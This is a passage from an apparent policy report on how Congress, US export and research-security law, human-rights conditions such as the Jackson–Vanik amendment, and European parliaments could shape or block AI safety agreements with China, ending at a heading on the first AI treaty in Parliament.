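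The act was not yet law on 4 December, and Congress had not voted on the final defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that a president might otherwise veto has a better chance of becoming law as part of that bill. The chip measures have support in both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three, and Senate Democrats had pressed Trump about export controls during Xi's September visit, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported.

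### Could a president trade chips for safety promises?

Under the law in force in early December, a president would probably not need a vote in Congress to offer China chips in return for safety commitments. The January rule loosened the limits on the H200 by regulation alone. The 2018 act allows export controls for foreign policy as well as security reasons, and it exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review. A president could promise, for example, to license a certain number of H200s if Chinese developers published their safety test results. There is no public evidence that either government has proposed such a deal. Bessent said the pledge on military AI was unrelated to competition over the technology.

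The AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent the president from offering Blackwell chips while its ban lasted. The president could still offer the H200, but Congress would get advance notice and could pass a resolution to block a sale. If the president vetoed the resolution, opponents would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. The procedure comes from the law on arms sales. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions under that law without ever blocking a sale.

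Informal objections matter more than these votes. Before an arms sale, the State Department usually consults the relevant committees in private, and it generally does not proceed while a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. If the Commerce Department adopted the same practice, one senator could hold up a deal on chips.

A president who challenged the act in court would have a weak case. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports under authority Congress has given them. Congress has taken such authority back before. Its defence act for fiscal 1999 moved commercial satellites from Commerce Department control to the stricter State Department system, after concerns about technology reaching China.

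Trading chips for safety commitments might also be a poor bargain. China could keep the chips after breaking its promise, so a sceptical senator would reasonably ask what Washington could take back. Washington could cut off rented computing power more easily, so licences for overseas data centres might be a better offer. Beijing has seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within months, and has shown limited interest in the H200. Offering chips might widen the range of safety terms that Beijing would accept, but it would also lose votes in Congress.

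### Theft and the rules it prompted

The case for these restrictions rests partly on convictions for stealing, or trying to steal, trade secrets. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting one of its engineers to speak at a Chinese university. In 2022 an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

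American developers also accuse Chinese companies of copying their models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In April 2026 the White House described "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly based in China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Restrictions on scientific exchange would do little to stop distillation, because it only requires using the product.

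Xu's case is the most relevant to safety research because an academic invitation was used to lure the target. The case is a reason to check who is behind an invitation and what a visiting expert will discuss. Ding stole from Google as an employee, so better internal security would have done more to stop him than limits on joint papers.

The main US policy on research security is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which Trump issued in January 2021. It requires federal agencies to make researchers disclose their foreign positions and funding when they apply for grants. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research-security programme, with training and rules on foreign travel. The memorandum does not forbid work with Chinese scientists.

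Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which bars people from federally funded projects if they belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". This is broadly a scheme in which a country such as China pays scientists on terms that harm their American employer or funder. Universities must also report gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from such countries to the National Science Foundation. The act generally leaves scientists free to publish, attend conferences and join open exchanges, so an American professor and a Chinese colleague could lawfully compare published AI tests.

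The SAFE Research Act, proposed by Representative John Moolenaar, would have removed much of that freedom by denying federal research money to scientists who had worked with any of a wide range of Chinese institutions in the previous five years. The House put it into the defence bill for fiscal 2026, and universities and scientists campaigned against it. Negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. Moolenaar tried again five months later with the SIRA Act.

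### The science agreement of 1979

The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, weeks after establishing diplomatic relations. It gives government agencies a common framework for joint projects, including rules on intellectual property. Universities and companies can work together without it. The two governments renewed it about every five years until 2023. Growing distrust then led them to extend it for only six months at a time, and it lapsed in August 2024.

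In December 2024 the Biden administration signed a five-year renewal of the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, backdated to August, without a vote in Congress. The new version covers only basic research and adds rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which in American policy include AI. A joint project on earthquakes could still proceed under it, but Model C would need a separate arrangement.

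The exclusion covers all AI work, including safety, even though sharing a format for accident reports is far less risky than sharing a model. The exclusion probably made the renewal easier to defend at home, since Republicans in Congress were objecting to any renewal by an outgoing president. The NASA spending ban (the Wolf Amendment) is just as broad, but it has a procedure for certifying harmless exceptions.

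### Research security in Europe

In May 2024, the EU's governments adopted a recommendation that member states help universities assess three risks: the loss of sensitive knowledge, foreign interference in research, and the use of research in ways that violate European values. Under the recommendation, which names no country, governments should keep their measures proportionate and respect academic freedom. Because it is not binding, an AI laboratory in Paris may face different rules from one in Prague.

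In January 2022 the Netherlands opened a National Contact Point for Knowledge Security, where universities can ask about a proposed partner, a guest researcher or a sensitive project. Several ministries and the intelligence services contribute to the answer, but the university decides. Unlike the US Entity List, this scheme lets a university consider the project as well as the partner. It could agree to write a joint paper on AI incident reporting with an institute but refuse to share pathogen data with it. The scheme relies on universities to ask, however. The Dutch government later drafted a law under which the state would screen people before they worked on the most sensitive technologies.

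### What happened to scientists

The best-known American crackdown was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to pursue economic espionage. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Many of the academics among them were charged over information they had left off disclosure forms. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

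In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower, and far more people think about leaving than leave. In the same survey, 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so these were mostly people the United States would want to keep.

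Publication records avoid some of these problems. In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to see what changed after the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere, especially when the measure of productivity included the impact of their papers. The gap was larger in fields with more US–China collaboration.

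That comparison is more convincing than a before-and-after count because both groups had foreign partners. But it cannot fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of the pandemic, which disrupted work with China in particular, or from those of the China Initiative itself. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese researchers were affected too. After the initiative began, those with American co-authors published lower-quality work on average and turned away from American partners.

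The second result is mixed for AI safety, though an American official might welcome it, because the United States also benefits if Chinese developers know how to keep their systems under control. Neither study covered safety research separately, but an AI specialist who depends on federal grants has the same reasons for caution as a biologist. The scientists most able to work with Chinese laboratories, because they know the language and the people, are also the most likely to fear an investigation.

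### Which safety work could rivals share?

In their risk analysis, Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. These are also among the easiest to publish under American export law. Companies can use a common definition of an AI incident only if it is public, and a method for checking chips is more credible if both sides have tried to break it. Tests for biological weapons are riskier and more likely to need licences. Verification hardware is harder to share than papers because a working prototype may include advanced chips.

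The law fits that analysis less well when its restrictions depend on who the partner is. The Beijing Academy can read an American paper on incident reporting, but an American company would need a licence to send the academy unpublished software for the same purpose. Security officials have a reason to be strict, because they cannot easily monitor how a listed institute uses what it receives. But a narrow exemption for incident reports and agreed testing protocols would carry little of that risk.

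The Commerce Department could create such an exemption by regulation, and Congress could later overturn it by statute. Publishing the list of permitted material in advance would reassure scientists who now avoid lawful contact and show sceptical members of Congress exactly what China was getting. Someone would also have to decide quickly whether a particular test or report qualified. Asia Society argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise follow-up work, an endorsement from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

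## Does making cooperation conditional on human rights work?

Some members of Congress would want more than safety from an AI agreement with China, and they could withhold approval or money until Beijing treated its people better. This is called human-rights linkage, in which a law makes trade or cooperation with a state depend on how it treats people. The best-known example is the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which Congress wrote for the Soviet Union and later tried to use against China.

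### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging would-be emigrants for their higher education. The fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews hoping to leave for Israel or the United States. That October, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries, then called most-favoured-nation status. Only Congress could lower the tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson, who had just attached demands to the SALT I arms agreement, and Representative Charles Vanik proposed that Congress refuse to do so until the Soviet Union let people leave.

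The Jackson-Vanik amendment became section 402 of the Trade Act, which President Ford signed on 3 January 1975. The section applies to communist and formerly communist countries. It denies such a country normal tariffs, US government credit and a trade agreement if the country stops its citizens from emigrating or charges them more than a nominal tax to do so (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). The text opens by referring to fundamental human rights, but its only condition concerns emigration.

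The president can waive the condition, usually for a year at a time. To do so, the president must tell Congress that the waiver will promote free emigration and that the country has given assurances about its future emigration practices. The waiver continues unless Congress overturns it. At first, either house could do that alone. The Supreme Court ruled such one-house vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and since 1990 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

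#### Why Moscow refused

Korey's *Jackson-Vanik* gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Korey worked with the Jewish organisations that campaigned for the amendment. The Nixon administration opposed it, but in December 1973 the House voted 319 to 80 to include the ban on credits. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then bargained with Jackson and two other senators while sounding out the Soviet government. In letters announced on 18 October 1974, Kissinger described how the Soviet Union would ease its emigration practices, and Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 emigrants a year as the minimum.

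Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Kissinger a letter rejecting that interpretation. Kissinger did not show it to the Senate, though he warned senators in early December that Moscow would repudiate any claim that it had given formal assurances. The Senate approved the waiver provision by 88 votes to 0 on 13 December, and Moscow published the letter five days later.

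Congress had meanwhile cut the reward through a separate amendment, which limited new US government credit for the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, when Moscow wanted more than $1 billion over three. On 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced that the Soviet government would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force. According to the transcript in the Department of State Bulletin, *Secretary Kissinger's News Conference of January 14* (1975), Moscow objected that the law interfered in domestic affairs and attached political conditions to trade. Jackson blamed the credit limit instead. "Immigration doesn't loom that large compared with credits," he said, according to JTA's *Jackson*. The two explanations are compatible, because Moscow might have accepted public conditions for a large loan, or a small loan without them.

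### Did more people get out?

The yearly figures cover Jews and their relatives and come from Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. They are rounded here, with the main destinations added together.

| Year | Emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | |
| 1972 | 31,700 | Exit fee, trade agreement, first version of the amendment |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Moscow stops enforcing the fee; war in the Middle East |
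| 1974 | 20,600 | Congress passes the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 14,300 | |
| 1977 | 16,800 | |
| 1978 | 28,900 | |
| 1979 | 51,400 | SALT II arms treaty signed; Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 21,500 | |
| 1981 | 9,500 | |
| 1982–86 | 900 to 2,700 a year | |
| 1987 | 8,200 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1988 | 19,000 | |
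| 1989 | 69,500 | |
| 1990 | 200,000 | First US waiver for the Soviet Union, on 29 December |

The best evidence for the amendment comes from before it became law. By March 1973, with 75 senators behind Jackson, Moscow had stopped enforcing the exit fee. According to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev responded to the proposal by holding a closed Politburo session that month. Mosaic's *Lessons and Myths of the Struggle for Soviet Jewry* (2019) argues that Moscow gave way because persecution had become expensive, and that street demonstrations had little to do with it.

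Critics point to the fall in emigration that followed the law. Perkovich (1988), in *U.S. Can Aid Soviet Jews by Lifting a Dubious Law*, calculates that emigration averaged under 13,000 a year from 1975 to 1986, against Jackson's minimum of 60,000. Kissinger also held that openly linking trade to emigration had sharply reduced emigration. But the law cannot explain the whole fall, because emigration had already dropped by 40 percent in the first half of 1974. Perkovich accepts that the 1973 war made many Jews reluctant to move to Israel, and that high oil prices reduced Moscow's need for American money.

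Both camps cite the rise in emigration in 1978 and 1979 as evidence for their view. Korey thinks Moscow was trying to win Senate votes for SALT II and reopen the question of trade and credit, so the amendment still gave it an incentive to let people leave. Perkovich credits the arms talks and the general improvement in relations. They agree that Moscow let people leave because it wanted something from Washington.

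Salitan (1989), in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*, doubts even that, comparing Jewish emigration with that of Soviet Germans. Emigration by Soviet Germans fell from 9,704 in 1976 to 7,226 in 1979 while Moscow's relations with West Germany were improving. Jewish emigration rose in the same years although, in Salitan's view, relations with Washington were getting worse. Salitan explains the changes by domestic pressures, including ethnic competition for jobs and, later, a labour shortage. Both groups left in far greater numbers from 1987, which suggests a general change of policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. Jewish emigration passed Jackson's 60,000 in 1989, a year before the first waiver, though the prospect of a waiver may have helped.

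The threat of the amendment probably ended the exit fee. The evidence that the law itself freed large numbers of people is much weaker.

### Twelve years of votes on China

Presidents waived the condition for China every year from 1980, at first with little argument. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, the waivers became contentious, and from 1990 the House voted every year on whether to end China's normal trade status. *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (Dumbaugh, 1998) notes that members debated political repression, weapons sales and the trade deficit, but rarely emigration, the law's only criterion.

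| Year | Proposal | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | End normal status | 247–174 | No vote | Status continued |
| 1991 | End normal status | 223–204 | Postponed | Status continued |
| 1992 | End normal status | 258–135 | No vote | Status continued |
| 1992 | Add conditions (override of first veto) | 357–61 | 60–38 | Veto stood |
| 1992 | Add conditions (override of second veto) | 345–74 | 59–40 | Veto stood |
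| 1994 | End normal status | 75–356 | No vote | Status continued |
| 2000 | Make normal status permanent | 237–197 | 83–15 | Became law |

The votes are from *Voting on NTR for China Again in 2001, and Past Congressional Decisions* (Dumbaugh 2001). Under the original one-house rule, the House would have ended China's trade status in July 1991 and July 1992, though members might have voted differently if they had expected their votes to count. The bills to add human-rights conditions came closer to becoming law. In March 1992 the Senate was six votes short of overriding President George H. W. Bush's veto of one.

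In May 1993, President Clinton then made the 1994 renewal of China's trade status conditional on its conduct, through *Executive Order 12850* (American Presidency Project, 1993). The order set two firm requirements, on emigration and on exports made by prisoners, and asked for "overall significant progress" on a broader list that included political prisoners and Tibet. A year later, Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, accepted that China had resolved the emigration cases but had not made overall significant progress. He renewed its trade status anyway and dropped the link, noting that exports to China supported over 150,000 American jobs. The White House (1994) said in a briefing that the order had produced some progress but had gone "as far as it could take us".

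Beijing had lobbied against the conditions for a year and saw that American exporters were on its side. The penalty was also too blunt to use, because Clinton could only raise tariffs on all Chinese imports or do nothing, whether China had missed one condition or all of them.

In 2000 Congress agreed to make China's normal trade status permanent once it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and created a commission to monitor human rights there. Opponents objected that the law removed leverage over both Beijing and the White House. They had a point about the White House, because even a failed resolution against renewing that status had forced presidents to defend their China policy every summer.

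### From countries to culprits

Russia remained subject to the amendment, a law about the right to emigrate, long after it had opened its borders. In 2002 Congress seemed ready to release Russia from it, but then Moscow banned American poultry. Thirty-eight states exported chicken to Russia, and their representatives lost interest in the release, so the amendment became a bargaining tool in the trade dispute.

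Congress lifted the condition in 2012, after Russia joined the WTO. The same act introduced penalties named after Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused Russian officials of a huge fraud and died in a Moscow jail in 2009. The penalties deny visas to the people responsible for his death and for other grave abuses, and freeze their American assets. The House passed the act by 365 to 43 and the Senate by 92 to 4. President Obama signed it on 14 December, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*. Moscow retaliated within weeks by banning Americans from adopting Russian children. Because the Magnitsky penalties apply to individuals rather than trade, Russia kept its normal trade status until it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

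The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 presumes that forced labour was used to make any goods produced even partly in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. US customs must keep these goods out unless the importer shows by clear and convincing evidence that they were made without forced labour. The House approved an earlier version by 428 votes to 1. The final text passed the House by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent.

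The act can achieve part of its purpose even if China changes nothing, because Americans stop buying the goods. The executive had already applied the same idea to surveillance. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, including the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. (European sanctions over Xinjiang had wider diplomatic consequences.)

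### When does a condition give leverage?

Research on economic sanctions gives modest grounds for hope. The best-known study, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counts 34 percent of cases as successes, a figure that other scholars dispute, according to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000). *Financial History* (2022) cites Robert Pape's estimate of about 5 percent, and a newer database in which the success rate averages about 30 percent and has declined since 1995. These studies cover sanctions with many aims, from stopping wars to settling trade disputes.

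Dursun Peksen (2009) found that economic sanctions tend to be followed by more torture, political imprisonment and killing by the targeted government. Emilie Hafner-Burton (2005) found less repression in countries whose trade agreements included enforceable human-rights terms, and little effect from agreements that only declared principles. However, governments willing to sign enforceable terms may already have been easier to influence. Counts of sanctions also tend to miss threats that worked, such as the one that ended the Soviet exit fee.

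The Soviet and Chinese cases suggest why some conditions work. An authoritarian government can end a fee or settle a list of emigration cases without giving up much, and outsiders can easily check that it has done so. Opening prisons to inspection or loosening control of Tibet, however, threatens its hold on power. The government must also want the reward, and Moscow lost interest in it after the credit limit. Finally, the government must believe that it will receive the reward if it complies and lose it if it refuses, but Beijing stopped believing that it would be penalized.

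A waiver can strengthen a condition or make it meaningless. Without one, a president cannot reward partial progress. Even a rise from 13,000 emigrants to 51,000 would have failed a strict test of free emigration. But if presidents renew the waiver every year whatever happens, the other government learns to ignore the threat. Pregelj found that every attempt in Congress to overturn a waiver failed. By the mid-1990s, members who voted against China's trade status were mostly expressing disapproval, which was safe because they knew that trade would continue.

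Such statements can still matter to dissidents and to voters. They should not be mistaken for pressure, however.

### Was arms control kept separate?

The Jackson–Vanik amendment covered trade and credit but not arms control. When the trade agreement collapsed, Kissinger announced that the policy of reducing tensions would continue. JTA's *Ford Reported Determined to Pursue Detente with USSR* reports that the White House expected no harm to other parts of that policy. Nuclear arms talks continued, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979.

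Human rights and arms control were closely linked in American politics. Late in 1974, some members of Congress argued that because a tough stance had worked on trade, Ford should also renegotiate the missile limits he had just agreed with Brezhnev at Vladivostok. In December 1987, thousands of people demonstrated in Washington for Soviet Jews before Gorbachev arrived to sign the missile treaty. President Reagan had promised to put human rights high on the agenda, according to JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. Soviet Jewish emigration in 1987 was about nine times the 1986 level.

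If Korey and Perkovich are right about 1979, Moscow eased emigration partly to help an arms treaty through the Senate, although no law tied the treaty to emigration. That kind of pressure requires a vote the other government cares about. China has no similar reason to please senators over an incident channel the president can set up alone.

### A human-rights condition on an AI agreement

The main argument for a condition is that Congress would otherwise approve abuses by its silence. The Chinese state uses AI to watch its citizens, most intensively in Xinjiang, and a law that welcomed China as a partner in AI safety without mentioning this could look like acceptance. (Some people would also object to any compromise with such a government.)

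Congress can speak out without linkage, however. It can condemn the surveillance, sanction the officials who run it and bar American companies from supplying it while a safety agreement stays in force. The worry about complicity is more serious for joint testing (Model C), because a technique for finding errors in a vision model might also improve a police camera system. The remedy is to limit what the two sides share. The NASA spending ban already contains a narrow rule of this sort, which keeps American staff away from officials directly involved in abuses.

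The main argument against a human rights condition is that both sides benefit from safety. Washington could deny Moscow low tariffs at modest cost to itself. But if it refused to open an incident channel with Beijing, American commanders would lose the same warning as Chinese ones. Kissinger made a similar point in January 1975. When a reporter asked whether the loss of trade would weaken Moscow's interest in good relations, he replied that the interest in preserving peace "must be equally shared by both sides".

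Both countries could benefit from an agreement, but if Beijing wanted it much more than Washington did, Washington might win concessions by attaching a human rights condition. However, the threat to walk away is believable only from people who would accept having no agreement, and some of them would be glad to see it fail. Perkovich writes that the first measure Jackson's aide Richard Perle drafted to obstruct the Soviet trade deal did not mention emigration. Jackson later accepted a waiver, though, which suggests that he would have let the deal proceed on the right terms. An opponent of AI cooperation could use a vote for human rights to oppose an agreement, by choosing a condition that Beijing would never meet, such as dismantling its surveillance network.

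In Putnam's terms, a condition can enlarge the American win-set while shrinking the Chinese one. The condition that passed 88 to 0 in December 1974 was popular at home, but the agreement it applied to had collapsed a month later. A verified training cap (Model D) might need 67 senators, so its supporters would be strongly tempted to win votes by adding a condition. If they are right about the danger, losing this agreement would also do more harm than losing any of the others.

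Conditions make more sense for anything Washington offers China in return for safety commitments. The United States can withhold advanced chips without making itself less safe, and those chips can also run surveillance systems. Congress could require proof that none go to the police in Xinjiang and let the president suspend licences for individual buyers, a penalty far easier to use than the one Clinton had in 1994. The proof would be hard to obtain, as it is under the rule meant to keep H200 chips from the Chinese military.

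## How can European parliaments block an agreement with China?

In 2021, the directly elected European Parliament refused to consider an investment agreement with China that the European Union had spent seven years negotiating. It refused because of a dispute that began over Xinjiang, although no European law made trade with China conditional on human rights. Parliament has never voted on the agreement. Whether it could block an AI risk agreement in the same way depends mostly on that agreement's legal form.

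### How the EU makes an agreement

Article 218 of the *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union* sets out the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends opening talks. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, authorises them and can give the negotiator instructions. The Commission usually negotiates, though the EU's foreign policy chief leads on security matters. The Council then decides whether to sign the text and, later, whether to give it final approval, which the EU calls "concluding" the agreement. On most subjects, each decision needs the support of 15 states with 65 percent of the EU's population, but foreign and security policy requires unanimity.

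Parliament votes between signature and conclusion. *Title V International Agreements*, the part of the treaty that contains Article 218, requires its consent for five kinds of agreement:

- association agreements, which create close and lasting ties with another country;
- the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights;
- agreements that set up institutions for cooperation;
- agreements with important consequences for the EU budget;
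- agreements on subjects where EU legislation needs Parliament's approval.

The last category is the broadest, because it includes trade and most regulation of technology. It dates from the Lisbon Treaty of 2009. *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU* explains that Parliament could veto far fewer agreements before then.

Members of the European Parliament can only accept or reject an agreement, by simple majority. In February 2010, soon after gaining this power, they voted 378 to 196 to reject an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank-transfer data. The United States and the EU negotiated more safeguards, and Parliament accepted the revised agreement that July.

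An agreement that deals exclusively with foreign and security policy does not need the European Parliament's consent. The Council must still keep Parliament informed, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Council's approval of an agreement with Mauritius on suspected pirates because the Council had not done so. On some other subjects, Parliament gives only an opinion. Agreements can also apply provisionally before ratification, according to EUR-Lex's *Ratification process*.

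Article 218 does not cover non-binding instruments. In 2016 the court ruled that the Commission needs approval from the Council, which represents national governments, even to sign one, but the ruling gave Parliament no vote. Much of the EU's current business with Beijing is done through non-binding instruments. The Chinese commerce ministry's *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (MOFCOM, 2026) records the first session of a new ministerial dialogue in June. In October the two sides agreed to halve China's exports of hybrid cars to Europe, according to *欧洲议会贸易委员会主席重提中欧贸易协定* (熊, 2026), apparently without a vote in Parliament.

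### The investment agreement

Talks on the EU–China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment began in November 2013. European companies wanted easier access to the Chinese market and fairer treatment there, as Taiwan News explains. On 30 December 2020, EU leaders and Xi Jinping announced an agreement in principle. Neither side has signed it.

On 22 March 2021 the EU's governments imposed sanctions over the mass detentions in Xinjiang, and China announced its own moments later. The European Parliament's *Chinese countersanctions on EU entities and MEPs and MPs* (2021) lists the targets on both sides.

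| | EU sanctions | Chinese counter-sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | Four current or former officials in Xinjiang | Five members of the European Parliament, three members of national parliaments, two scholars |
| Organisations | The security bureau that ran detention centres | Parliament's human-rights subcommittee, the committee of the 27 governments' security ambassadors, a German think tank and a Danish foundation |
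| Effect | Travel bans and frozen assets | No entry to China or business there; the entry ban also covered families |

One of the five members, Reinhard Bütikofer, chaired Parliament's delegation for relations with China. Beijing had therefore punished people whose votes it would need.

Parliament responded on 20 May with a resolution that passed by 599 votes to 30, with 58 abstentions. Members said that the sanctions had "justifiably frozen" any consideration of the agreement, and that China must lift them before Parliament would deal with the agreement. They also asked the Commission to use the agreement as leverage on human rights, and warned that lifting the sanctions would not guarantee their consent.

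The resolution was not binding, and no vote on the agreement had been scheduled. The Commission was still checking and translating the text, and Parliament did not expect to review it until 2022, according to Reuters' *EU executive slows push for China investment deal*. But the large majority showed the Commission that sending the agreement to Parliament would be pointless.

### Where the agreement stands now

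China lifted the sanctions on Parliament's members and committees in April 2025, after about six months of meetings. DW links the timing to Donald Trump's disruption of world politics, which Beijing seemed keen to exploit. *China lifts most EU sanctions, excludes former MEP* (The Annapurna Express) reports that Bütikofer, who had left Parliament by then, remained under sanctions. *China lifts sanctions against European Parliament members* (The Brussels Times) reports the same of the Belgian legislator Samuel Cogolati.

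Parliament resumed contact with China but did not return to the agreement. Within weeks, the head of trade at the EU's delegation in Beijing said the EU had "no intention" of reviving it (Sim). By March 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was suggesting a trade agreement with China in the longer term. The Commission replied that Beijing would first have to address Europe's economic complaints, which include subsidies, excess factory capacity and export controls (Liboreiro 2026, *Not so fast*). Sabine Weyand, the Commission's outgoing top trade official, called the investment deal "an agreement from another time and for another China" (Bermingham, *China-EU investment deal should stay in 'deep freezer', outgoing trade chief warns*).

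The agreement still has some support in Parliament. Euronews' *EU should revive talks on broader China trade deal, top MEP says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bernd Lange, who chairs the trade committee, called for a broader agreement with China that might revive the investment chapters. He did not clearly endorse reopening the whole text.

### Why did Parliament freeze it?

Four explanations are common, and they predict different things.

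| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Members were defending Parliament | A freeze when China punishes members, with support even from people who like the agreement; a fresh start when the punishment ends | The freeze came as predicted. The fresh start did not |
| Human rights | A refusal because of the abuses themselves, for as long as they continue | Parliament condemned forced labour in Xinjiang in December 2020 but declared the freeze only after the counter-sanctions |
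| Objections to the text | Opposition whether or not sanctions are in force | Two large groups opposed the text, and the agreement stayed frozen after 2025 |
| Pressure from Washington | A retreat when Washington objects | EU leaders reached the agreement despite American doubts |

The best evidence that members were defending Parliament comes from Iuliu Winkler, a Romanian conservative who was drafting the trade committee's opinion on China. He favoured the agreement but said in June 2021 that it was not yet time to ratify it, and the committee adopted the opinion by 38 votes to 0, according to Agence Europe. Conservatives, liberals, social democrats and Greens had all backed the May resolution. Although they disagreed about the agreement, they all objected to China blacklisting their colleagues.

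Objections to the text could not have produced that majority. Human Rights Watch (2021) notes that members were unhappy about forced labour, the hurried end to the talks and the lack of ways for victims to seek redress. Reuters reported that the Social Democrats and Greens opposed the agreement, but those two groups held less than a third of the seats. Without the counter-sanctions, the agreement might well have passed.

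Human rights mattered less directly. The EU imposed sanctions because of the abuses in Xinjiang, and China retaliated against those sanctions. But according to EEAS's *European Parliament Delegation Resumes Interparliamentary Meetings in China* (2026), members were willing to resume meetings in China in May 2026 even though they described its human-rights situation as deteriorating.

Washington's influence is the hardest to trace, but there is little sign that American pressure caused the freeze. Shortly before the December 2020 announcement, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's choice for national security adviser, publicly asked for early consultations with Europe about China, but EU leaders went ahead anyway. Allied diplomacy may have helped start the dispute, since the United States, Britain and Canada sanctioned Xinjiang officials on the same day as the EU. Parliament's resolution also called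 for closer coordination with Washington.

Parliament has since treated the United States in much the same way. In January 2026 it suspended work on a trade deal with the United States after President Trump threatened tariffs on European allies over Greenland, according to Xinhua's *European Parliament delays decision on EU-U.S. trade deal* (2026). Trump eased the threat, and by March Parliament's negotiators had agreed to move the legislation forward (RANE, 2026). Members seem to resist coercion from any country. They returned to the American deal within two months because European governments still wanted it. By the time China lifted its sanctions, the Commission no longer wanted the investment agreement, so Parliament had no deal to take up again.

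Parliament's defence of itself therefore best explains the 2021 freeze, while Europe's economic grievances explain why the agreement is still frozen. Beijing could settle the dispute with Parliament by making an announcement, but that would not resolve the economic grievances.

### Britain and Germany

A 2010 law requires the British government to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, another 21 sitting days begin, and the Commons can repeat this indefinitely. It appears never to have done so. The House of Lords can only make the government explain why it still wants to ratify. In January 2024 the Lords voted 214 to 171 to delay a treaty that would have sent asylum seekers to Rwanda, but the government ratified it that April.

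Britain's asylum plan with Rwanda began in 2022 as a non-binding memorandum, on which Parliament had no right to vote. Britain also used a memorandum in April 2024, when it agreed with the United States to test AI models together. A British minister could sign a similar memorandum with China. But neither a memorandum nor a treaty changes British law by itself, so a limit on what AI models companies may train would still need an act of Parliament.

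Germany gives its legislature more control over binding treaties. Under Article 59 of its constitution, a treaty that governs the country's political relations or requires federal legislation must be approved by a federal law, which the Bundestag, the lower house, has to pass. The Constitutional Court reads "political relations" narrowly, to mean matters such as Germany's independence or its weight among other states. A treaty banning the most powerful AI systems could meet that test, and it would need legislation in any case.

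The court has given the Bundestag less say over political commitments. In 1999 NATO adopted a new strategy that allowed for operations outside its members' territory. A left-wing party argued that the government had in effect rewritten the NATO treaty without asking the Bundestag. The court ruled in 2001 that the strategy was not a treaty and did not need the Bundestag's approval. By the same reasoning, a German chancellor could probably join a non-binding pledge on military AI without its approval.

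### The first AI treaty in Parliament

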